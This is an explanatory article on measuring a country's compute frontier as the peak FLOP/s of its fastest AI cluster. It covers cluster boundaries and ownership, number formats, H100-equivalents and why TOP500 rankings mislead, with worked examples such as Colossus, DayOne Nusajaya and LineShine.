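# The national compute frontier: the peak FLOP/s of a country's fastest AI cluster as a limit on frontier training

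## What the measure is and why it is used

The national compute frontier is the peak speed, in operations per second, of the fastest single AI cluster operating in a country. Analysts use it to estimate the largest AI training run that anyone could do inside that country. It describes only the hardware located there. A country can have a high figure without having produced a notable model, and its companies can train good models on machines abroad.

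The measure has no standard name. Most writers refer to a country's largest AI supercomputer, cluster or data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used "AI supercomputer" for a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training. Epoch AI, the research group that hosts their data, later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" because it also covered machines that do other work, and has since replaced it with a database of data centres. European Union officials prefer "AI gigafactory", which the think tank interface describes as basically a political name for what the industry calls a GPU cluster. The nearest published use of "frontier" is in a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which tracked the world's largest single data centre by total peak speed. Narrowing that to one country gives something close to the national compute frontier, but Epoch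 AI warns that the largest data centre may not operate as one training cluster.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing images. Google makes its own kind, called the TPU. AI chips have circuits dedicated to this multiplication, very fast memory, and support for short number formats, which are less precise but faster to compute with. The Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as a reference for comparison, can perform up to about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

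A cluster joins many of these chips with a fast network so that they can share one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster loosely as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if it is spread across several places. It adds that the chips in an AI cluster are usually housed together in a large data centre, because communicating over distance is less efficient. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee.

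A training run produces a model by processing a vast amount of text or images in batches and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) after each batch so that it predicts the data a little better. For a large model, this takes weeks or months. Training uses more compute than any other part of building a model. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, though serving millions of users requires a great many copies.

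### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measure its speed, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, or one petaFLOP/s, does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP of work in a day (86,400 seconds). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models national computing power, uses this amount as a unit, the petaFLOPS-day. Two such chips sharing the job perfectly would run at twice the FLOP/s and complete the same number of FLOP in half a day.

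The abbreviation "FLOPs" is ambiguous because some people read the final letter as a plural and others as "per second". The LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* argues for dropping it, and a comment there describes a real mix-up. Someone in an online forum wrote that the human brain uses about 10^16 flops and that GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020) took about 10^23 flops to train, and concluded that training had used ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is an amount of work, so dividing the second by the first gives a time. If both estimates are right, GPT-3's training equalled ten million seconds of one brain's activity, or a little under four months. The same mistake in a statute would turn a limit on the computation used to train a model into a limit on the speed of hardware.

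### From the speed of a cluster to the capability of a model

A country's fastest AI cluster limits the largest training run the country can host, because the compute in a run cannot exceed the cluster's peak speed multiplied by the time the run takes. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, so the cluster also limits, more loosely, how capable a model trained there can be.

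The link between compute and capability is tighter at the top of the field than below it. Researchers have known since about 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern called a scaling law. Sastry and colleagues caution that scaling laws predict this error better than they predict performance on any particular task. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied task performance directly, using the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, technical progress common to the whole field, the lasting advantages of particular developers, and factors specific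 to each model.

At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. The best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first, while shared technical progress over that time was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained just 32% of the variation. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score also fell about 50-fold. A country with a small cluster can therefore hope to reproduce results that were impressive a few years ago, but matching the current best models is much harder.

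The exact percentage is less reliable than the direction of the finding. It comes largely from decomposing the scores of two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, using data that end in March 2025. On a test of difficult mathematics, compute's share was lower, at around three-quarters.

A cluster's speed limits how much computation it can do in a given time, but a slow cluster can do any amount if it runs long enough. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs grew longer by a factor of 1.4 each year between 2019 and 2025. But running longer helps a country with a much slower cluster only a little. Suppose the leader trains a model in three months, and another country's fastest cluster has a tenth of the speed. The same run would take thirty months there. The compute used to train the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that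 rate, the largest runs would be about 36 times larger by the time the slower cluster finished.

Sastry and colleagues make the same inference for a single cluster, noting that anyone who knows its specifications can work out whether it can train a system with given compute needs. Extending this to a whole country also requires assuming that a training run stays inside one cluster. The result is only an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out that owners often divide their clusters between users or run many jobs at once. A high figure is therefore not evidence that anyone is training near that limit.

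### Measures that people confuse with it

A country's total AI compute is the combined compute of all its AI chips, wherever they are. A country with twenty separate clusters of 5,000 chips has twice the total compute of a country with a single cluster of 50,000 identical chips, and could serve about twice as many users. But the country with the single cluster could host a training run ten times larger in the same time.

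The fastest American cluster has much less computing power than the country as a whole. The American systems that Pilz and colleagues had found operating by March 2025 added up to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses performance as a number of H100 chips. Colossus, the largest, made up less than a quarter of that total. Its true share was even smaller, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity.

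Most national comparisons report total AI compute, which is the right statistic for questions about deployment because most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI in the United States and China. This figure doesn't show how large a training run any other country could host, because the remaining 10% could be in a few large sites or hundreds of small ones. Many governments lack even the total. The OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* found that many countries had drawn up AI strategies without fully assessing whether their domestic computing infrastructure would be enough.

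The training compute of a country's best model is also a different measure, because it counts the total FLOP used in a completed training run. This total may be far below what the local hardware allows, since companies also need their clusters for experiments and for serving customers. It can also exceed what the local hardware allows if the developer rented machines in another country. Many large systems are available through cloud services, so their users may be elsewhere. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Colossus had a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers in March 2025, and at that speed it would have done 10^26 FLOP in under six days. Real runs are slower than peak, but the gap is still far too wide to use either measure as a substitute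 for the other.

A third source of confusion is press coverage of the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The list ranks machines on a 64-bit benchmark suited to scientific simulation, and it includes only those whose owners volunteer them. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, ranked first in June 2026, ahead of El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but this does not mean that China had the fastest AI cluster. El Capitan was the largest known publicly owned AI supercomputer in March 2025, but had only 22% of the AI performance of Colossus.

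### Why governments look at clusters

Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model almost for free, so a government has few ways to stop one from spreading. In the 1970s, the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Their makers publish their speed, whoever holds them can disconnect other users, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues base the general case for compute governance (policy that acts on AI through the chips and clusters it needs) on these properties.

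The largest AI clusters have become harder to hide since early 2024, when the example used to make this point was a cluster of 20,000 H100s drawing a little over 25 megawatts. By November 2026, the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracked, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in Indiana, had an estimated 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Hardware on this scale costs billions of dollars, and the sites need permits, power connections and cooling equipment that is visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one independent way to check compliance with future AI agreements.

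Epoch AI finds sites under 100 megawatts harder to spot than larger ones, and the fastest cluster in a country without big AI companies may well be that small. Even a clear picture of a building doesn't show what job is running inside.

Sastry and colleagues also set out several objections to governing AI through compute at all. Some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. Reporting duties can expose private or commercial information, and control over chips can concentrate power. They suggest limiting such policies to industrial-scale computing, which partly answers these objections, though they don't all agree on which policies would be desirable. Progress in algorithms is the most difficult objection for a measure of speed. If developers need less compute each year for a given result, a cluster of fixed FLOP/s can train a more capable model each year, and any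 threshold set in FLOP/s gradually comes to correspond to more capable models.

Governments and analysts use the measure to plan investment, set rules and judge competitiveness. The European gigafactories, for example, are meant to give Europe sites large enough to train frontier models. Rules can attach duties to clusters above a given speed. A November 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page judged China's competitiveness from one site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Horinger is not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents there, while its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry gives 123,000 for a campus elsewhere in the same region. Using the Horinger figure for China's national compute frontier would therefore understate it by at least a third.

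## Deciding what counts as one cluster, and as a country's own

To calculate a national compute frontier, an analyst must first decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, and what makes a cluster belong to a particular country. Analysts have no agreed answer to either question. At one large site in Malaysia, the choice of cluster boundary alone can change the figure by a factor of eight.

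### Where one cluster ends

Public information rarely shows whether a system can train large models efficiently, so Pilz and colleagues considered four ways to define a cluster in their dataset. A cluster could be the chips in one building, the chips on one campus, the chips within a fixed distance (they mention 2 or 5 miles), or any set of chips able to train a large model, however far apart.

The functional definition, which sets no distance limit, best fits the purpose of the measure, because the number of chips that can share the job limits a training run. But applying it requires knowing how chips connect within and between sites, which Pilz and colleagues found that public reports almost never include. The definition would also make a cluster's size depend on current training methods, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models using chips on several campuses.

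Buildings are much easier to identify, and chips in the same building are probably well connected. But developers often put several buildings on one site and run fast links between them, so counting each building separately would split one cluster into several.

Counting all systems within a fixed distance as one cluster would solve that problem, but Pilz and colleagues couldn't do this because they didn't know the precise location of most systems in their dataset. Any radius is also somewhat arbitrary, and in a crowded data centre park it could group unrelated systems.

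They counted a campus as one cluster on the condition that high-bandwidth links joined its chips, but they didn't require proof of the links. They included systems that were fast enough on paper but had poor networks, because an owner can upgrade the network for roughly 10–20% of the system's total cost. For Colossus, with hardware worth about $7 billion, that would be $0.7–1.4 billion. Including these systems is sensible for estimating what a country could soon train, but it overstates what a badly connected site can train today.

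The campus boundary also leaves out any capacity that a developer could add from a second site. It can be hard to tell whether a reported system is on one campus. Pilz and colleagues had the most difficulty with company systems and with China, where the only published figure for a computing zone is sometimes a total across several campuses. They left 36 systems out of their analysis because the chips were, or might have been, in more than one place. A figure for a "zone" or a "project" therefore needs a breakdown by site before it can be treated as a figure for one cluster.

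Epoch AI uses a looser boundary in its database of data centres. It groups nearby buildings that run AI hardware and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. Its rule of thumb, though not a hard limit, is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart, slightly more than the 5 miles (8 km) that Pilz and colleagues considered. The buildings need not be networked together.

This works well for tracking construction, power and cost. But if a landlord rents adjoining buildings to three companies with separate clusters, the database could list them as one data centre with their combined speed, even though none of the companies could use all of it. The database does exclude ordinary servers, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* restricts "compute" to the capacity of AI-specialised chips.

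Datasets also differ in the smallest system they include. Pilz and colleagues counted only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leader at the time. In March 2025, when the leader was Colossus, that threshold was about 2,000 H100s. By 30 November 2026, the leader in Epoch AI's data was Colossus 2, with an estimated 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so the same rule would now exclude anything below about 15,000. A country whose largest cluster has 10,000 H100s would have qualified in March 2025 but would not qualify now, even if the cluster had not changed. The rule makes sense in a study of the world's leading systems, but a national comparison shouldn't record a zero for a country because its clusters fall below the cut-off.

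### Location, ownership, use and law

A cluster can count as a country's own because it is on the country's territory, the country's companies own the chips, its developers use them, or its law governs them. The leading American sites belong to the United States by all four criteria. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and both are American companies. Elsewhere, the criteria often assign a single cluster to different countries.

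The national compute frontier is based on location, which is the easiest of the four to establish. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database listed a country for all 96 data centres, a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71. It labels each identification of an owner or user as confident, likely or speculative, and anyone who cites a name from the database should include the label.

Epoch AI records who owns the AI hardware, who may not own or operate the building. For example, a property company might own the building and rent space to a cloud provider, which buys the chips and rents them to an AI developer. Investors in another country might own the property company. "Foreign-owned" could describe any of these arrangements, so a table should name the asset as well as the owner.

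A country's companies can use chips that are owned and located elsewhere, as a deal in Malaysia shows. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, TikTok's Chinese parent ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to deploy the chips for AI research and development. Aolani would buy the chips for ByteDance to use, so the capacity is Malaysian by location but Chinese by use. Much of it may not have existed yet in March 2026, when Aolani said it was operating hardware worth only about $100 million.

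Use is the most relevant of the four for judging whose companies can build strong models, but a count by use can change fastest, even when no chips move. In mid-November 2026, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies trying to rent capacity abroad before Washington restricted their remote access. By early December, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), those three companies were revising their spending plans because the restrictions had tightened.

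More than one country's law can apply to a cluster. The host government regulates the site and can give orders to its operator, and the governments of the companies that own or use the chips can give orders to those companies. The United States also uses export controls to restrict what happens to advanced American chips after they leave the country, so it can affect a cluster even if no American company owns or uses any part of it.

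### DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia

DayOne Nusajaya is a campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. For part of November 2026, it ranked fifth in the world by IT power (the electrical power available to the computing equipment) in Epoch AI's data and was the only site in the top five outside the United States. It had dropped out of the top five by 30 November, after Meta's Prometheus site entered the list.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates 584,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.16 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, with 473 megawatts of IT power. That is nearly five times the estimate for the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia.

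More than half of the Malaysian figure depends on an assumption about when the last four buildings start operating. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings were running by the end of 2024, with 34,000 H100-equivalents. By January 2026, four more looked complete, which raised the estimate to 282,000. In April, some work was still going on around the edges of the last four. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and another three to bring them to full capacity, so it counted them as operational from 2 October. The chip types, Nvidia's H100 and B300, are also estimates.

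The operator's figure is only a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. DayOne's *Green Malaysia Data Center* gives a combined 390 megawatts for Nusajaya and a second campus, Kempas, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya alone. But DayOne was already reporting 390 megawatts in service in January, when Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya was 240 megawatts, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Epoch AI also leaves out three older buildings on the campus, because the later phase was reportedly the first in the region able to support large-scale AI computing. A careful analyst would give 584,000 as the best estimate for October 2026 and add that the last visual evidence supported 282,000.

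Where the cluster's boundary is drawn matters even more than the construction schedule. The last four buildings account for about 302,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 75,000 each if they are alike. If a cluster has to fit inside one building, the largest at Nusajaya is about an eighth of the campus total. If a cluster can be any set of chips able to train one model, the largest could have up to 584,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the network between the buildings and how the operator has divided them among its customers.

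#### Who owns and uses it

Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user. DayOne operates the campus. In July 2025, Mokhtar and Hawkins described it in Bloomberg's *Oracle said to partner DayOne in Indonesia for cloud services plan* as the international arm of the Chinese data centre operator GDS Holdings, with headquarters in Singapore. By 2026, DayOne's two largest shareholders were the investment firms Coatue Management and Hillhouse Investment, according to w.media's *DayOne files confidentially for US IPO*.

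Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* describes a template that other Chinese companies could copy: spin out the international assets, reduce the parent company's stake, and bring in new investors and directors. If sites are classified by the landlord's nationality, a few share sales could therefore change a site's classification without changing who can train a model there. The landlord's nationality also doesn't show who owns the chips, which may all belong to customers.

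The evidence on users covers DayOne as a whole, so it doesn't show that most of Nusajaya is Chinese capacity in practice. Mokhtar and Hawkins cite the research firm SemiAnalysis for the claim that ByteDance was by far DayOne's largest customer, with Oracle second. But DayOne has other sites, and Epoch AI's timeline for Nusajaya has only the first two buildings operating in July 2025, with about 6% of the compute now estimated there, so the ranking doesn't show who took the other 94%.

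The one other customer known by name is Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. It had rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, according to a Bloomberg News report covered in Reuters' *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which doesn't name the campus. Even if all 18 megawatts were at Nusajaya, they would be less than 4% of its IT power.

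#### Which country it counts for

The whole site counts for Malaysia by location and for Singapore by the operator's headquarters. Some of it probably counts for China by use, and some perhaps for the United States, but the public evidence doesn't support a split. The site can't yet count for any country by chip ownership, so the analyst should enter "unknown" for that criterion instead of the landlord's nationality.

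Malaysian law applies to the site, but American decisions also matter a great deal there. On 24 November 2026, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, citing the risk that they would divert advanced hardware to unauthorised users (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Three of the seven, including Speedmatrix, were listed under Malaysia. In response, the Malaysian trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host the blacklisted companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes this as advice, although the ministry also promised action against anyone found to have broken the law.

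By early December, DayOne had reportedly told its lenders that it was ending the Speedmatrix contracts. If so, an American decision ended a tenancy on Malaysian soil within about a week, with the Malaysian government's cooperation. The blacklist named particular companies and Malaysia chose to support it, so the episode doesn't show that Washington controls Nusajaya. But listing the site only under Malaysian jurisdiction would leave out a government that can affect who uses it.

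The effect on future capacity is less clear. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one person's opinion about planned sites, so it is not a reason to reduce the estimate for existing buildings.

### Stargate UAE

G42, a technology company backed by the United Arab Emirates, is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI is the intended user. In May 2025, the partners announced plans for a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Only the part in operation can count towards the Emirati frontier. The rest should be listed separately as planned capacity, however firm the plans are.

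The cluster counts for the UAE by location, and for the United States by use to the extent that OpenAI is the tenant. G42 is the builder, but ownership depends on who buys the chips. Microsoft has also invested $1.5 billion in G42 to build AI data centres in the region, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. That investment doesn't make G42 American, but it is another reason to record the builder, the chip owner and the user separately.

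An important legal difference from Nusajaya is that the American government has authority over OpenAI, the main intended user, as well as the power to set conditions on exporting the chips. The Emirati government has authority over the site and influence over the builder. Whether Emirati developers could train a model there would depend on how much capacity their contracts reserve for them, which can't be inferred from the size of the cluster.

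### Matching the definition to the question

- For questions of legal control, count by location and use the campus as the boundary, because permits and inspections apply to sites. Include foreign-owned clusters, and note any other government with power over the chips or the companies. Nusajaya counts for Malaysia, with the United States named beside it.

- For access in a crisis, start from the clusters on the country's territory and subtract whatever a foreign owner, customer or government could withhold. Leave out capacity rented abroad. Count only chips that already have a network good enough for training, since there may be no time to install a better one. Malaysia could include only the part of Nusajaya that it has a legal or contractual right to use, and this may be none of it.

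- For competitive strength, count by use. Find the largest cluster on which the country's developers can train, wherever it stands, and use the functional boundary if there is evidence about the network and the campus if there isn't. Chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia count for China while its access lasts. Show this figure next to the one for clusters at home, with a date on both.

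## Calculating a cluster's peak FLOP/s

The peak speed of a cluster is the number of chips in it multiplied by the peak rate of one chip. If a cluster has several types of chip, the analyst does the multiplication for each type and adds the results:

peak FLOP/s = (chips of type A × peak rate of A) + (chips of type B × peak rate of B) + …

Chip makers publish several peak rates for each chip. The rate depends on the number format and on whether the maker assumes the chip can skip half the work (the sparse rate) or not (the dense rate). Using the wrong format can double the result, and so can using the sparse rate. Pilz and colleagues use the dense rate, which is the right one for training.

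### Two worked examples

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers:

27,648 × 1.25 × 10^14 = 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak rate, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so one multiplication covers both:

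200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Colossus was therefore about 57 times as fast as Summit. It had 7.2 times as many chips, and each chip was 7.9 times as fast.

Pilz and colleagues' paper gives two values for Summit's peak performance. The table of leading systems lists 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but a footnote lists 3.5 × 10^19, which is ten times too high. Dividing the footnote's figure by the number of chips gives 1.27 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each V100, which would make it faster than the H100, a chip Nvidia released five years later. This check takes a few seconds and is worth doing for any published total.

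When a cluster mixes old and new chips, all the rates in the sum must be for the same number format. The V100, for instance, has no fast 8-bit floating-point mode, and adding its 16-bit rate to an H100's 8-bit rate would give a total that isn't the cluster's peak in either format.

### Number formats

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow more precision. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7, and the 16-bit formats two or three. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, and a 4-bit number 16. Pilz and colleagues compare high precision to writing a sum of money to the last cent, and low precision to rounding it to the nearest billion dollars.

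Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with shorter numbers because training adjusts the weights through a very large number of small, noisy corrections, and a little rounding error in each one usually does no harm. Shorter numbers take up less memory, move between chips faster and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more of them per second.

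Developers mostly trained in 32-bit formats until the late 2010s, when they moved to 16 bits. By 2025 they were partly moving to 8 bits. They generally keep some of the calculation in a longer format and use the short one for the big multiplications, which take most of the time. Pilz and colleagues mention 4-bit numbers only for running some finished models. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, though Nvidia's newer chips do, so 4-bit totals can't be used to compare new clusters with older ones.

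The table applies Nvidia's published rates for the H100 to a cluster the size of Colossus.

| Format | Peak rate per H100 (FLOP/s) | 200,000 chips (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 16-bit, dense | 9.89 × 10^14 | 1.98 × 10^20 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1.98 × 10^15 | 3.96 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 × 10^15 | 3.96 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 × 10^15 | 7.92 × 10^20 |

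The highest total for the same machine is nearly sixty times the lowest. Two rows are also identical, so if a source gives a rate of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 without its format, the figure could be either 16-bit sparse or 8-bit dense.

Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit performance for most of their analysis, partly because it is available for more systems. Epoch AI's documentation for the GPU clusters database shows a 16-bit rate for 442 of 482 systems and an 8-bit rate for only 237. In addition, 8-bit rates overstate the training speed of clusters from the early 2020s, whose chips offered the format before developers widely trained in it. However, 16-bit rates leave out the speed that developers have since gained by moving to 8 bits. Among the leading company-owned systems, peak performance grew 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits and 3.2-fold at 8 bits.

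The 16-bit dense figure is the safest default for a national compute frontier, especially for comparisons over time. For clusters built since about 2023, it makes sense to give the 8-bit dense figure as well.

#### How the format changes the gap between the United States and China

Pilz and colleagues give national totals for March 2025 in two units. In 16-bit FLOP/s, the American systems in their data add up to 9.1 × 10^20 and the Chinese systems to 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of 4.8. In H100-equivalents, which they calculate here from the lowest-precision format each chip supports (down to 8 bits), the totals are 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. They write that the American total is almost 9 times the Chinese one, which matches neither ratio.

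The gap widens because the Chinese systems gain much less from the move to 8 bits. Their total would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents if every chip doubled its speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does, and about 96,000 if none sped up. The reported total is 110,000, close to the bottom of that range. The same calculation for the United States gives a range of 460,000 to 920,000, and the reported total of 850,000 is near the top.

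Some of this difference may come from missing data. Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip, and many give a performance figure without its number format. An analyst who knows only a system's 16-bit rate can't credit it with a faster 8-bit rate. So the ratio of 7.7 probably reflects a real weakness in older and Chinese-made chips, but may exaggerate it. The choice of unit hardly affects the European Union's position, as the American total is 16 or 17 times as large either way.

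These are totals for many clusters, but the same problem arises in comparing the fastest cluster in each country.

### Dense and sparse figures

Since 2020, Nvidia's AI chips have had a mode that skips multiplications by zero. It works when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and it doubles the theoretical peak rate. Engineers can sometimes prune a finished model to fit this pattern without losing much quality, but developers rarely train large models this way. The doubled rate is therefore a poor measure of the training run that a cluster could host.

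Nvidia's specifications prominently list the sparse rates, with a note that they assume sparsity. Press releases tend to omit that note when they multiply the rate by thousands of chips. A common label for the result is "AI exaflops". An exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s, but "AI" doesn't specify the number format or whether the figure is dense or sparse.

#### Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and an advertised 21 exaflops of AI performance. Dividing 21 exaflops by 5,448 chips gives 3.85 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip. The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU that has the same peak rates as the H100. The only rate in the table above that is close to the per-chip figure is the 8-bit sparse rate, 3.96 × 10^15.

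At the dense rate, Isambard-AI has a peak of 1.08 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The advertised number is therefore about four times the 16-bit dense figure. Colossus, at 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, was 37 times as fast as Isambard-AI when both are measured at the 16-bit dense rate, but using Isambard-AI's advertised number would give a ratio of only about 9.

The chip count is about right, so the exaggeration comes from the rate per chip. Pilz and colleagues worked out how many AI chips a system contains from the number of "cores" TOP500 publishes for it. A GH200 counts as 204 cores, 72 in the CPU and 132 in the GPU. The June 2026 entry for Isambard-AI's main phase has 1,028,160 cores, which makes 5,040 chips, and the small first phase adds another 168. The total is 4% below the advertised count, but a benchmark run need not use every chip.

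### H100-equivalents

Analysts express a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak FLOP/s by that of one H100, but they don't all use the same figures for the two peaks.

According to its documentation, Epoch AI divides a cluster's highest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit rate, ignoring the 4-bit rates of newer chips. Pilz and colleagues do the same for their national totals, but in their table of leading systems they divide the cluster's 16-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate.

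The two methods agree for H100s but may differ for other chips. Frontier, the successor to Summit at Oak Ridge, uses AMD chips that are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its peak is 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s in both formats. It counts as 14,566 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit method and 7,283 by Epoch AI's method. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who used one method for Frontier and the other for a rival machine could be wrong by a factor of two when comparing them. Epoch AI warns that the unit isn't well defined and recommends treating it as a rough guide, though it says the unit works fairly well for machines built since about 2021.

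Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows the conversion at work. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.60 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second since August 2026, having estimated the chips from satellite images and other indirect evidence. The H100's dense 8-bit rate is 1.98 × 10^15:

1.60 × 10^20 ÷ 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 81,000 H100-equivalents

Mistakenly dividing by the H100's 16-bit rate would give 162,000. Epoch AI writes "operations" here instead of "floating-point operations" because some chips do 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers.

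Converting H100-equivalents back to 16-bit FLOP/s is accurate only if the source used the 16-bit definition or if the chips double their speed at 8 bits. Multiplying Frontier's 7,283 H100-equivalents by the H100's 16-bit rate gives half of Frontier's true peak.

H100-equivalents also measure only peak arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues point to AMD's MI300X, which has a higher peak than the H100, but which the research firm SemiAnalysis judged less useful for large-scale training because of its software. They expect a similar problem with Chinese chips, so 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger may well train a model more slowly than 81,000 actual H100s. For running models, the unit can instead understate a chip's performance. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but keeps up with it on some of this work because its memory is fast.

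### Why the TOP500 is the wrong source

The TOP500's benchmark, LINPACK, measures how fast a machine solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers train in much shorter number formats, which speed up some chips far more than others.

Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku ranked seventh and ninth on the June 2026 list, with LINPACK results of 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Eagle's LINPACK result is about a quarter higher than Fugaku's, but its 8-bit peak is nearly seven times as high, at 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s compared with 4.3 × 10^18. The gap is wider at 8 bits because Eagle uses H100s, while Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips that specialise in low-precision arithmetic.

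#### LineShine

LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that took first place in June 2026, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on LINPACK and kept its position in November. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI, and the machine's specifications support that view.

LineShine has no GPUs. It runs on a Chinese processor called the LX2, with 304 cores and built-in circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Each processor can reach 241.2 teraFLOP/s (2.412 × 10^14) at 16 bits, according to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. Jack Dongarra, its author, also created the LINPACK benchmark. The list gives 13,789,440 cores for the whole machine:

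13,789,440 ÷ 304 = 45,360 processors

45,360 × 2.412 × 10^14 = 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That equals about 11,000 H100s, or less than 6% of Colossus as it stood in March 2025.

The 8-bit figure is higher. Dongarra gives a total of 40.2 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method. (Multiplying his rate per node by the 22,680 nodes would give 22,000.) But the LX2 does its 8-bit work on whole numbers, while developers who train in 8 bits mostly use floating-point formats, so 11,000 is the better estimate for training. LineShine would pass Pilz and colleagues' 1% threshold for inclusion in a dataset, now about 15,000 H100-equivalents, only on the 8-bit figure. By either estimate, LineShine is far smaller than Horinger.

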